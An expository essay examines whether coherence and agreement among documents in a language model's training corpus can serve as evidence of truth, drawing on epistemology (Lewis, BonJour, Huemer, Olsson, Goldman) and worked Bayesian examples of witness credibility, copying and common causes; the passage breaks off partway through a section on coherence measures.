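# Whether coherence across a training corpus can be a reliable proxy for truth

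## What it means to treat agreement as a sign of truth

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word in a very large body of existing writing, its training corpus. Many people wrote that text, and it mixes true and false statements with no labels to tell them apart. Several methods for making models truthful, or for extracting knowledge from them, rely on the idea that true statements fit together better than false ones. Philosophers have argued about this idea for over a century, mostly with human witnesses and beliefs in mind, and in recent decades they have used probability theory to work out when the fit among a set of reports makes them more likely to be true.

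A set of claims is coherent to the extent that the claims do not contradict one another and each makes the others more probable. For example, these three different claims cohere: John was at the scene of a robbery, he owns a gun of the type the robber used, and he deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. Agreement is the special case in which several sources assert the same claim, as when several bystanders all name John as the robber.

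Suppose some documents in a corpus say that cracking your knuckles a lot may cause arthritis, while others say, correctly, that it does nothing in particular. A learner that has only the corpus cannot examine anyone's hands. It can count the documents on each side, but the popular answer may well be false, so it needs some other basis for preferring one answer. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, starts from the same puzzle. Models trained on contradictory text tend to prefer the correct answer. Known predictors of accuracy, such as how often a fact appears in the corpus, do not explain why training alone should favour one of two answers that occur equally often and in the same format. Without an explanation, nobody can predict when the preference will fail.

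Coherence is one possible explanation. The true answer may fit better than the false one with whatever else the corpus contains about joints, cartilage and the causes of arthritis. But the false answer also fits with related ideas: a cracking sound suggests damage, damage suggests wear, and wear suggests arthritis.

### Three claims about coherence

Philosophers have made three quite different claims for coherence, and methods for language models need only the most modest of them.

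The boldest claim is that truth consists in coherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth* sets out this view, on which a proposition is true because it coheres with some specified set of propositions, not because it matches a fact in the world. British idealists such as F. H. Bradley held a view of this kind. Bertrand Russell's 1907 objection is still the best known. "Jane Austen was hanged for murder" coheres with one set of propositions, just as "Jane Austen died in her bed" coheres with another. Defenders reply that the specified set must be one that people actually believe, and nobody believes the set that includes the hanging. That reply may rescue the theory, but it is little help to a learner facing a corpus, where many of the incompatible sets have real believers.

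Coherentism, by contrast, is a claim about justification: a person's belief is justified when it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. It appeals to some philosophers because it stops a regress. If every belief needs a reason and every reason needs another, the chain never ends. Coherentists such as Laurence BonJour avoided this by arguing that justification applies first to the whole system, and to individual beliefs only as members of it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology* points out that most modern coherentists reject the coherence theory of truth. Coherentism is a minority position, and BonJour later gave it up.

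The claim that coherence is evidence of truth is modest, because someone can accept it and still hold that truth is correspondence with the facts and that observation is what justifies belief. Brand Blanshard made a stronger claim in 1939. He argued that since coherence is the test of truth, truth must consist in coherence; otherwise nothing would guarantee that the test gave the right result. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible. If coherence is a good but fallible test, we should expect coherence and truth to diverge occasionally. A method for language models needs only a fallible test, but such a test can be good in one setting and worthless in another, and the philosophical argument does not settle whether coherence is a good test in a training corpus.

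### The isolation objection and the agreeing witnesses

Coherence is a relation among claims, so a reader can establish it without looking at anything else. A well-plotted novel, for example, is coherent even though its events are invented. A system's coherence therefore may not be evidence about the world, a concern that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* calls the isolation objection. The entry pairs it with the alternative systems objection, which holds that for every coherent system there conceivably exist others that are equally coherent and incompatible with it. At most one of these systems can be wholly true, and coherence alone cannot single it out.

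Coherentists have mostly answered by giving a special role to beliefs that lie close to experience. BonJour picked out beliefs that arise involuntarily and without inference, such as the belief, on looking up, that there is a computer on the desk. Experience enters the system through these beliefs. Coherentists also argue, following the philosopher C. I. Lewis, that several matching testimonies in court can support a verdict that none of them would support alone, so the agreement itself must provide some of the support.

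This is a fair description of courts, but it relies on two conditions that courts usually meet and a bare set of claims does not. Each witness has individual credibility, meaning that their report is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The witnesses are also independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one witness's report does not change the probability of another's. Witnesses who saw the robbery from different windows meet both conditions fairly well, unlike witnesses who read about it in the same newspaper.

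### Credibility and independence as probabilities

Both conditions are statements about probability, and the easiest way to work with them is Bayes's theorem in its odds form. The prior probability of a claim is its probability before some piece of evidence comes in, and the posterior probability is its probability afterwards. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 amounts to odds of 1 to 4. The theorem is then a multiplication:

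posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

Suppose a claim starts at odds of 1 to 4, and a certain kind of author would assert it with probability 0.6 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. One such assertion has a likelihood ratio of 3, so it raises the odds to 3 to 4, a probability of about 0.43. If a second author of the same kind independently asserts the claim, the odds triple again to 9 to 4, or about 0.69. The claim is now more likely true than false, which neither assertion could achieve alone. If the second author instead faithfully copies whatever the first one wrote, a reader who has the original learns nothing more about the claim. The copy is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 4.

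Individual credibility, in these terms, is a likelihood ratio above 1, and independence is what permits the multiplication.

### How a model learns from text, and what it represents

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes next-word training. The model receives the opening of a passage, such as "New Orleans is in", and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually then fine-tune it into a chat assistant, often by asking people to rate its answers and training it towards the answers they rate highly.

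Hofweber, Hase and colleagues argue in *Are language models rational?* (2024) that a base model may have no beliefs at all, even if its internal states represent the world, because nothing in next-word training refers to truth. A belief is defective if it is false, but a base model's internal state is defective only if it predicts text badly, and an inaccurate but simpler picture of the world might predict text very well. They think fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers could change the standard. Herrmann and Levinstein resist the related inference from what a system's training aims at to what the system tracks. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth in some domains because doing so is useful.

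The two positions are compatible. A base model may not be subject to any norm of truth and still learn to distinguish true statements from false ones, if that helps it predict what people write. The claim that coherence is evidence of truth depends only on the model making this distinction. But the isolation objection returns here in a concrete form, because a base model's only contact with the world is through the people who wrote its training text. If their reports carry no information about the truth, the model has no other source for it on most matters of fact.

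As a model processes a sentence, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that takes only these activations as input and predicts some property of the sentence, such as whether it is true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare probing to inferring from a brain scan whether a person believes the claim she is thinking about. Probes and similar methods have worked well for some properties. For example, researchers have recovered the state of the board from the activations of a model that plays Othello. Truth is harder to detect because, in any list of well-settled statements a researcher can compile, other properties coincide with it, such as being both true and easy to verify online.

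A model's latent knowledge is what it represents internally, whether or not that appears in its output. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the example of a model that predicts camera footage. The model may represent that someone has tampered with the camera even though the footage it predicts looks normal. Similarly, a base model might represent that cracking knuckles is harmless but still produce text saying that it causes arthritis, because such passages usually go on that way.

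### Two test sets

The knuckle question comes from *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions on health, law, finance and other subjects that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the questions to draw out what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that are probable given the training text. *HalluLens* (2025), a later benchmark, also describes these falsehoods as frequent in training data.

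Lin and colleagues contrast them with plain failures of learning. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812, but the product is 152,643. Another model, or another attempt, would probably have produced a different wrong number. Such errors are scattered, as independent mistakes tend to be. The arthritis answer is a systematic error, which people agree on because a shared belief, rule or source produces it.

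When Lin and colleagues tested language models on their questions in 2021, the largest models in a family generally gave fewer true answers than the smallest. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 gave a true but useless answer, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. The researchers had excluded many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which biases the comparison against it, but other families of models showed the same trend. Those models are long obsolete, but the result shows how a model can give fewer true answers as it gets better at learning its corpus.

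*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school math word problems. According to the paper, each problem takes two to eight steps of mostly basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. Because solvers can make many different mistakes in a six-step problem, their wrong answers would probably vary more than they do on TruthfulQA. An exception would be a problem whose wording leads solvers to misread it in the same way.

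### Where to look for coherence, and what to ask of it

Researchers can measure coherence among the documents in a corpus, among a model's internal representations, or among a model's answers. For documents, they check whether statements by different authors support or contradict one another. For representations, they might check whether a probe that classifies a statement as true also classifies its negation as false. For answers, they can ask a model the same question forty times and count how often it gives the same answer.

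What counts as a source depends on where agreement is measured. In a corpus, the sources are the people who wrote the documents, and their independence depends on who copied whom and who learned from the same teacher. Forty replies from one model all come from the same parameters, so a misconception stored there can appear in every reply. A corpus and a model trained on it can also differ in coherence. For example, the corpus can be evenly split on whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, while the model's answer is always that it does.

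Coherence can be measured without an answer key, which is its main practical attraction. Herrmann and Levinstein remark that nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but it must be one or the other. A model that rates both as very probable has therefore made a mistake. But coherence is a weak test, since a model that is certain the number is odd, and certain it is not even, would pass.

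Whether coherence is worth anything as evidence in a particular case therefore depends on the answers to four questions.

1. Are the sources individually credible? If their reports are no more probable when the claim is true than when it is false, there is nothing for agreement to build on.

2. Are their errors independent? Scattered errors rarely agree, so agreement counts for a good deal where errors scatter, and for much less where one rule, belief or source could have produced all of them.

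3. Is there a rival set of claims that fits together as well? What most people in a society believe, for example, may be nearly as coherent as what is true, and a method that looks only for coherence could settle on either.

4. Is there any outside check? For the knuckle question that would be a study of people's hands, and for a problem in GSM8K somebody doing the sum again.

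## Witnesses who give the same answer

The simplest case of coherence is several people asserting the same thing. In a 1946 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, C. I. Lewis imagined some rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report may do little to confirm the story, and the story may have been improbable to begin with. Lewis thought their agreement would still make it highly probable, because a false witness has a very large number of other stories to choose from. Agreement by chance would be like drawing repeatedly from a huge lot of marbles and getting the one white marble every time.

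Lewis required each report to have some credibility of its own, however slight. Laurence BonJour used the same example in 1985 but rejected this condition. He argued that as long as the witnesses are independent, enough agreement can only be explained by their telling the truth, even if we would not have believed any of them alone. This mattered to him because, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Against Coherence* explains, he wanted to justify beliefs about the external world by coherence alone, without first granting credibility to any of them.

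The dispute matters for a training corpus because nobody has checked how reliable most of its authors are. If BonJour is right, agreement among documents is evidence of truth even when we have no reason to trust any one of them.

### What independent reports are worth

Let h be the prior probability of a claim. Let p be the probability that a witness asserts the claim if it is true, and q the probability that the witness asserts it if it is false. The prior odds are h/(1 − h), and one report multiplies them by p/q. If the witnesses are independent, p and q stay the same whatever the other witnesses have said, so n reports multiply the odds by (p/q)^n. Converting the odds back into a probability gives

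P(claim | n reports) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − h)/h) × (q/p)^n)

Take a claim with a prior of 0.1 and witnesses with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4. One report raises the probability to only 0.143, but five raise it to 0.46, ten to 0.865 and twenty to 0.997. These figures illustrate Lewis's point. But if p and q are equal, every power of q/p is 1, so the probability stays at 0.1 after any number of reports.

Lewis also thought that we need not know how credible the reports are, provided they have some credibility. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that this cannot be right, because the final probability depends on the initial credibility as well as on the agreement. With p = 0.51 and q = 0.49, for example, it takes about a hundred reports to have the same effect as the ten above. Someone who knows only that a set of authors is slightly better than useless cannot tell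 whether ten agreeing documents should convince them or barely change their mind.

Two reports can be independent in this sense even when one makes the other more likely. In an example from *Coherence & Confirmation* (Poston, 2021), a son reports a leak in the bathroom. His report makes it more likely that there is a leak, and therefore that his sister will report it too, even if the children have not spoken to each other. Their reports are still independent because the leak is the only connection between them. The Condorcet jury theorem, a result about majority votes, also assumes this kind of independence.

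### Huemer's theorem

In 1997 Michael Huemer turned BonJour's claim into a statement about probability and proved that it was false. Write A for the claim, and W1 and W2 for the first and second witness's assertion of it. The theorem has two premises:

- No individual credibility: neither report changes the probability of A on its own, so P(A | W1) and P(A | W2) both equal P(A).
- Conditional independence: if A is true, the probability of getting both reports is P(W1 | A) × P(W2 | A), and the same rule holds with not-A in place of A.

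It follows that P(A | W1, W2) = P(A), so the agreement has no effect.

If a report leaves the probability of A unchanged, then by Bayes's theorem the report is equally probable whether A is true or false. Because the two reports are conditionally independent, we can multiply their probabilities, and the product is also the same whether A is true or false. The pair therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, which is the case p = q in the formula above. Huemer headed this proof "Coherentism refuted". Olsson later extended the result to witnesses who assert different things, such as that Robert has a gun and that Robert is a professional criminal. If neither report changes the probability of its own content, the two together do not change the probability that both contents are true.

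Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, gives a case that shows why many people find this hard to accept. Each of ten suspects has a probability of 0.1 of being guilty, and twenty witnesses independently name Smith. If the witnesses were lying, they could have named any of several other people, so surely they would not all have named the same one.

With ten suspects, a witness with no individual credibility is nine times more likely to lie than to tell the truth. It is a mistake to treat the two as equally likely. Suppose that a truth-teller always names the culprit and a liar picks at random among the nine innocent suspects. If Smith is guilty, only a truth-teller names him, so the probability that the witness names him is 0.1. If Smith is innocent, only a liar names him, and the probability is 0.9 × 1/9, which is also 0.1. Three liars are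 unlikely to all pick Smith, but Roche quotes Tomoji Shogenji's reply that three witnesses with no individual credibility are 729 times less likely to be all truthful than all lying. The two improbabilities cancel exactly, whether there are three witnesses or twenty.

A witness who is equally likely to lie or tell the truth has a likelihood ratio of 9 in this case. If one such witness says Smith is guilty, the probability that he is rises from 0.1 to 0.5. With two it rises to 0.9, and with three to 0.988. Our intuition about the twenty witnesses is correct for witnesses like these, but each of them has individual credibility.

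### Two replies on behalf of coherentism

Roche thinks that BonJour had witnesses of this kind in mind. BonJour wrote that agreement could work even among habitual liars, whose reports are "much more likely to be false than true". Roche reads him as saying that a report lacks credibility if it leaves the claim at a probability of 0.5, and has negative credibility if it leaves the claim below 0.5. Lewis's condition concerned whether the report changes the probability at all, so the two may have been arguing about different things. If witnesses to the same crime lie four times out of five and one of them names Smith, he is probably innocent. But the report still doubles the probability of his guilt, from 0.1 to 0.2, and five independent reports naming him raise it to 0.865.

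Roche's main argument is that coherentists need not deny individual credibility, only that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. He adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who has highly reliable clairvoyance but no reason to think so, and who comes to believe that the President is in New York. Norman's belief has individual credibility because it makes it more probable that the President is there, but a coherentist can still say that it is unjustified. Olsson had argued that BonJour's theory was supposed to differ from Lewis's precisely by doing without individual credibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also calls the 0.5 reading non-standard and suggests that it may be more charitable not to attribute it to BonJour.

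Roche may well have successfully defended coherentism as a theory of justification. But he concedes that agreement supports a claim only if the reports are more probable when the claim is true, which is the important point for someone who wants to extract truth from a corpus.

Poston's reply is more ambitious. He describes crossing his young son's dark bedroom one night and seeing an odd shadow, which he dismissed. A day later the boy, who was about two, came out of the room and said something like "snake". A few days after that, his six-year-old daughter, playing with her brother, said "Oh, it's a snake". The children often pretended there were animals around, and Poston says none of the three events alone made him think there was a snake in the house, but together they did. He emptied the room of furniture and found a snake.

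According to Poston, Huemer's premise of no individual credibility described his state of mind before he noticed that the events fitted together, but not afterwards. He compares this to assuming a coin is fair and then getting 723 heads in 1,000 flips. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair can never learn otherwise by Bayes's theorem, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1. A sensible person would drop the assumption. Poston models this with a rule from the philosopher Christopher Meacham, which lets people return to their underlying standards of evidence and recalculate their probabilities.

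Some of Poston's listeners objected that an ideal reasoner would have given the toddler's remark a little weight from the start. Poston answers that a rational person may do so but does not have to. Either way, his account is about the order in which a person's opinions change. Once the person has revised their view, each report has individual credibility, as Lewis required. Going back to their underlying standards would not have helped if those standards had given the children no chance of responding to a real snake.

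Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, also questions whether probability is the right tool. He uses a model by the philosopher Paul Thagard, which sorts claims into accepted and rejected to satisfy as many constraints as possible. Accepting a hypothesis together with the evidence it explains satisfies one constraint, and accepting one of two rival hypotheses while rejecting the other satisfies another. For a single report, "the witness is truthful" and "the witness is misleading" tie with a score of 2. When several witnesses agree and have had no observed contact, truthfulness scores higher, as BonJour expected.

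But a tie between truthful and misleading is different from a report that carries no information. If we read the tie as even odds, then with ten suspects the witness's single report raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.5. Thagard's model seems to get its result by starting with a witness Lewis would have called credible.

### Scattered and systematic errors

Lewis's argument relies on false witnesses having many stories to choose from. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) applies the idea to criminal trials. If an eyewitness gives unusual testimony that would clear the defendant, a court may suspect the witness made it up. If a second, independent eyewitness gives similar testimony, the suspicion weakens, because two liars would rarely invent the same unusual story.

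How much agreement between witnesses helps depends on how their errors are distributed. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and each witness is independently right 40% of the time. Two witnesses both give the right answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If errors are spread evenly over the nine false answers, the two give the same wrong answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 1/9 = 0.04. Two witnesses who agree are therefore right with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, although each alone is usually wrong. For three witnesses who all agree, the probability is 0.96.

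Now suppose that one false answer is so tempting that everyone who makes a mistake gives it. Two witnesses agree on that answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so two who agree are right with probability 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 0.31. This is lower than the 0.4 for one witness alone, and a third agreeing witness lowers it to 0.23.

This holds even though every witness is individually credible and none has spoken to another. If we do not know which false answer is the tempting one, a report of any given answer is six times more probable when that answer is true than when it is false. But the errors are not independent, because every witness who is wrong gives the same tempting answer. The second witness therefore repeats the first one's answer with probability 0.6 if it is wrong and only 0.4 if it is right. The second report has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, so it counts against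 the answer.

Most real questions lie between these extremes. If witnesses are right 40% of the time, a second agreeing report makes their answer more likely to be true when two mistaken witnesses give the same wrong answer less than two thirds of the time, and less likely when they do so more often.

Errors can be systematic even if the witnesses have never met. Roche, following Catherine Elgin, notes that if every liar has a strong reason to accuse Smith and no reason to accuse anyone else, we should expect them to agree. Similarly, people who have never read each other's writing can all reason, mistakenly, that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis.

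### Copying

Witnesses can also lose their independence by listening to one another. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and a rumour that many people repeat without access to the facts. He asks how much a second believer, Y, adds to a first believer, X. The likelihood ratio for both beliefs is the ratio for X alone multiplied by

P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is true) / P(Y believes it | X believes it, and it is false)

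A blind follower, Y, believes whatever the guru, X, believes, so both probabilities are 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. Y is exactly as reliable as X, but that reliability doesn't make Y's agreement further evidence. Even if Y follows X only 80% of the time, or 40%, Y's agreement adds nothing as long as the percentage is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

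When witnesses copy each other only some of the time, their agreement still adds a little evidence. Suppose, as before, that the prior is 0.1, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, but that nine of the ten witnesses copy the first with probability 0.9 and otherwise report independently. If the first witness has asserted the claim, each of the others asserts it with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96 if it is true, and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 if it is false. Each of these nine reports therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.02. All ten reports raise the probability to 0.168, whereas ten independent witnesses would raise it to 0.865, and two would raise it to 0.2.

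A small group can outweigh a large one if its members' opinions are more independent. Goldman argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice would not have to side with them, because he thinks creationists' opinions depend more heavily on those of their leaders. Barnett similarly argues in *Belief Dependence* that if we could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared opinion is worth only as much as the opinion of one of them.

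Goldman does not require complete independence. Y's agreement adds evidence whenever Y is more likely to share X's belief if it is true than if it is false. Y might have witnessed the event separately, or might have listened to X's reasons, looked for objections and found that they failed. In both cases Y had some chance of catching X's mistake. In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. The algebra is sound if a follower is equally likely to agree whether the leader is right or wrong, but real followers may not meet that condition. A disciple who would desert a guru after an obvious blunder is more likely to agree when the guru is right.

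The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that we should presume experts are independent until we have evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field very often take their views from the same third person. Similar caution applies to a corpus in which many pages repeat an encyclopedia entry or a news agency's story, since the number of pages may depend more on how easy the text was to copy than on whether it is true.

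### Common causes

When witnesses copy one another, each extra report adds less evidence, but it still helps a little. If a common cause could have led them all to the same error, further agreement can make their answer less likely to be true, even when such a cause is very unlikely.

Suppose that there is a 1% chance that something makes every witness assert the claim whether or not it is true, such as a bribe or a misleading photograph that all of them saw. Otherwise they are independent, with p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 as before. The likelihood ratio of n unanimous reports is then

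(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.6^n) / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4^n)

For small n, the terms with powers are much larger than 0.01, and the ratio grows almost as it would for independent witnesses. But as n increases, 0.6^n and 0.4^n both shrink towards zero while 0.01 stays constant. The ratio peaks at 4.3 with five reports, falls to 1.6 with ten and then approaches 1. Ten unanimous witnesses are hardly stronger evidence than one, because by then the common cause explains their unanimity better than the truth of the claim does.

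Starting from a prior of 0.1, the probability of the claim after n unanimous reports is:

| Witnesses | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 | 0.143 | 0.458 | 0.865 | 0.997 |
| All but the first copy it with probability 0.9 | 0.143 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.199 |
| 1% chance of a common cause | 0.142 | 0.324 | 0.150 | 0.100 |
| No individual credibility, p = q | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

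Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, studied this effect in several settings. In one, archaeologists in Britain find a Roman pot that could have been made in either Britain or Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element in British clay gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, so the archaeologists repeat it. But some manufacturers in both countries added the element to their clay. Their pots make up 1% of the finds and test positive 90% of the time, whichever country they come from. As positive results accumulate, the probability that the pot is British rises until the fifth positive result, then falls back towards 0.5.

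They applied the same model to police identity parades, using error rates from experiments in which people watched a staged crime. Witnesses failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and the researchers estimated that they would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. A biased parade, such as one in which the suspect stands out, leads 90% of witnesses to pick the suspect regardless of guilt. The model's prior probability of guilt is 0.5. If 1% of parades are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability peaks at five witnesses, and ten in agreement are weaker evidence than three.

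Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of ancient Jewish law, under which a defendant went free if the judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court, unanimously found him guilty of a capital crime. The rule makes more sense if a single dissent can make the majority's verdict more credible. In the example with a 1% common cause, suppose that nine witnesses assert the claim and the tenth does not. The common cause would have made all ten assert it, so the dissent rules it out. The probability of the claim is then 0.74, compared with 0.15 when all ten agree.

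These results depend on how the failure works. Gunn and colleagues assume that bias affects either every witness or none, and that biased reports carry no information. If a contaminated test remained slightly accurate, confidence would fall as contamination became the likely explanation, then rise towards certainty as the weak evidence accumulated. If most contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at the proportion of contaminated pots that were British. For a corpus, the relevant failure is a misconception that many authors share. Nobody knows how common such misconceptions are across all possible questions, but a rate of 1% does not seem high.

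### When dependence helps

Dependence can strengthen the evidence from agreement as well as weaken it. Huemer came to think that his refutation of coherentism had relied too heavily on conditional independence. In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), he derived a general condition under which two sources can jointly raise the probability of a claim even though neither is individually credible. As he explains in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, a summary of his 2011 article of the same name, the second witness must be more likely to assert the claim if it is true than if it is false, given that the first has asserted it. Goldman used the same inequality to decide whether a second expert adds anything.

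Suppose that if a claim is true, two witnesses both assert it with probability 0.4, neither does with probability 0.4, and exactly one does with probability 0.2, equally likely to be either. If the claim is false, the three probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Each witness asserts the claim half the time whether it is true or false, so one report alone is not evidence for or against it. But the two are four times as likely to both assert the claim if it is true, so when both do, a prior probability of 0.1 rises to 0.31.

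Lewis's own notion of independence permits this case. As Olsson notes, Lewis required only that one report not make another more probable if the reported claim is false. He said nothing about what happens if it is true. On that weaker definition, BonJour's claim can be correct.

However, the witnesses in this example also both stay silent four times as often when the claim is true as when it is false, so their shared silence confirms it just as strongly. Huemer proved that shared silence always confirms the claim when neither witness has individual credibility and their agreement supports the claim. He doubted that coherentists would welcome this result, and proposed a different definition, under which a single report is worthless if the claim's probability stays the same when one witness asserts it and the other does not.

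The new definition removes the problem with silence, but it brings back individual credibility in Lewis's sense. If the second witness agrees with the first, the probability ends up higher than it was before either report, and if not, it ends up the same. The probability after the first report alone is a weighted average of these two results, so the first report must already raise it.

It is hard to think of ordinary witnesses who agree only when they are right. A more natural case is witnesses who agree on incidental details, and Duddy (2014), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the impossibility results do not apply to it. Suppose the witnesses in the ten-suspect case, who lie nine times out of ten and so have no individual credibility, each also mention the colour of the getaway car. There are ten equally likely colours, and truth-tellers give the right one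 while liars pick at random. One witness who names Smith and a blue car leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1. But two truth-tellers always agree on the colour, while two liars agree on it only a tenth of the time, so if both witnesses name Smith and a blue car, the probability rises to 0.53.

The reports in this case are also connected through the colour of the car, which makes a match harder to fake, but only if the liars invent their details separately. If they had both read the same false account, they would match on the car as easily as on the name.

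### Witnesses of unknown reliability

The formula for n reports treats p and q as known, but we often have to judge whether witnesses are reliable from what they tell us. Agreement between them can help us do this too.

Olsson built a model of the situation, which Poston sets out in detail. Two people, Jones and Smith (a witness this time), both say that Forbes committed a crime. Either both were close by and are perfectly reliable, or both were far away and name a suspect at random. Let r be the probability that they are reliable, and f the prior probability that Forbes did it, which is also the chance that a random witness names him. After both have named Forbes, his probability of guilt is

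(r + f² × (1 − r)) / (r + f × (1 − r))

Suppose there are ten suspects, so f is 0.1, and r is also 0.1. One report raises the probability of guilt from 0.1 to 0.19 but does not affect the probability that the witnesses are reliable, because a reliable witness and a random one are equally likely to name Forbes before we know who did it. Two reports raise the probability of guilt to 0.57 and the probability of reliability to 0.53, because reliable witnesses always agree, whereas random ones agree only by coincidence. A third such report would raise both probabilities above 0.9.

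This is close to what Lewis and BonJour meant when they said that agreement makes truth-telling the best explanation. But Lewis's condition still applies. Olsson proved that in this model two agreeing reports raise the probability of guilt only if each would raise it alone, and that a single report raises it unless we are certain that the witnesses are unreliable.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann also studied witnesses whose reliability is uncertain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they distinguish models that hold reliability fixed from models that update it as reports come in. They used the fixed kind in the detailed proof of their impossibility theorem about measures of coherence. If reliability is fixed, every independent report multiplies the odds by the same amount, but if we update it, a surprising agreement also makes us trust whatever else the witnesses say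 more.

Agreement is much weaker evidence of reliability when there are few possible answers. With only two suspects, witnesses who answer at random will often agree. If r is again 0.1, two matching reports raise the probability that the witnesses are reliable to just 0.18. With labels such as "true" and "false", two careless labellers will also often agree, but two careless solvers of a long arithmetic problem rarely will.

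Olsson's model also assumes that unreliable witnesses choose suspects at random and independently. If they instead all repeat one source that picked a suspect at random, they agree as often as reliable witnesses do. Two matching reports then leave the probability of reliability at 0.1 and the probability that Forbes did it at 0.19, the same as after one report, and more witnesses would not change either figure. But we can also ask the witnesses a second question, with ten possible answers, to which we already know the answer. Reliable witnesses will always answer correctly, while a source that guesses afresh has a one in ten chance. A correct answer therefore raises the probability that the witnesses are reliable to 0.53, the same as two matching reports do when unreliable witnesses guess independently.

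## Reports that differ but fit together

In a corpus, documents that make different claims that support each other are more common than documents that repeat one claim, which are rare. For example, one author writes that cracking your knuckles does not wear down the cartilage, and another writes that people who do it get arthritis no more often than anyone else. Before a learner can use this fit as evidence, it needs to know whether a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true than a less coherent one, other things being equal.

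### Two ways to measure coherence

In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed measuring coherence by comparing how probable it is that all the claims are true with how probable it would be if they had nothing to do with each other:

Shogenji measure = P(all the claims are true) / (P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × ... × P(claim n))

Unrelated claims score 1, and claims that tend to be true together score more. David Glass and Erik Olsson independently proposed a measure of overlap, which runs from 0 to 1:

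Overlap measure = P(all the claims are true) / P(at least one of them is true)

Olsson compares the two measures using witnesses to a robbery. If there are ten equally likely suspects, the scores are as follows:

| What the two witnesses report | P(both true) | Shogenji | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both: Steve did it | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Both: Steve, Martin or David did it | 0.3 | 3.3 | 1 |
| One: Steve, Martin or David; the other: Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

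Any complete agreement gets the top overlap score, while the Shogenji score is higher when the agreement is more specific. The probability that both reports are true would not measure coherence by itself, because it is the same whether two witnesses both name only Steve or give lists that have only Steve in common.

The measures can disagree badly. In another of Olsson's examples, all and only students like to party, and all and only octogenarians watch birds. Four claims describe a murder suspect as a student, a partygoer, an octogenarian and a birdwatcher. Each claim is more probable given the other three, yet the story is absurd. If 10% of people are students, 5% are octogenarians and one in 10,000 is both, the overlap score is below 0.001, but the Shogenji score is 4, higher than for unrelated claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several more measures and reports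 no consensus on which is best.

### Adding a claim that makes sense of the others

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is not truth-conducive on any reasonable measure. In their example, a detective has strong evidence that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes the detective's set of beliefs more coherent but less likely to be entirely true, because the added belief could itself be false.

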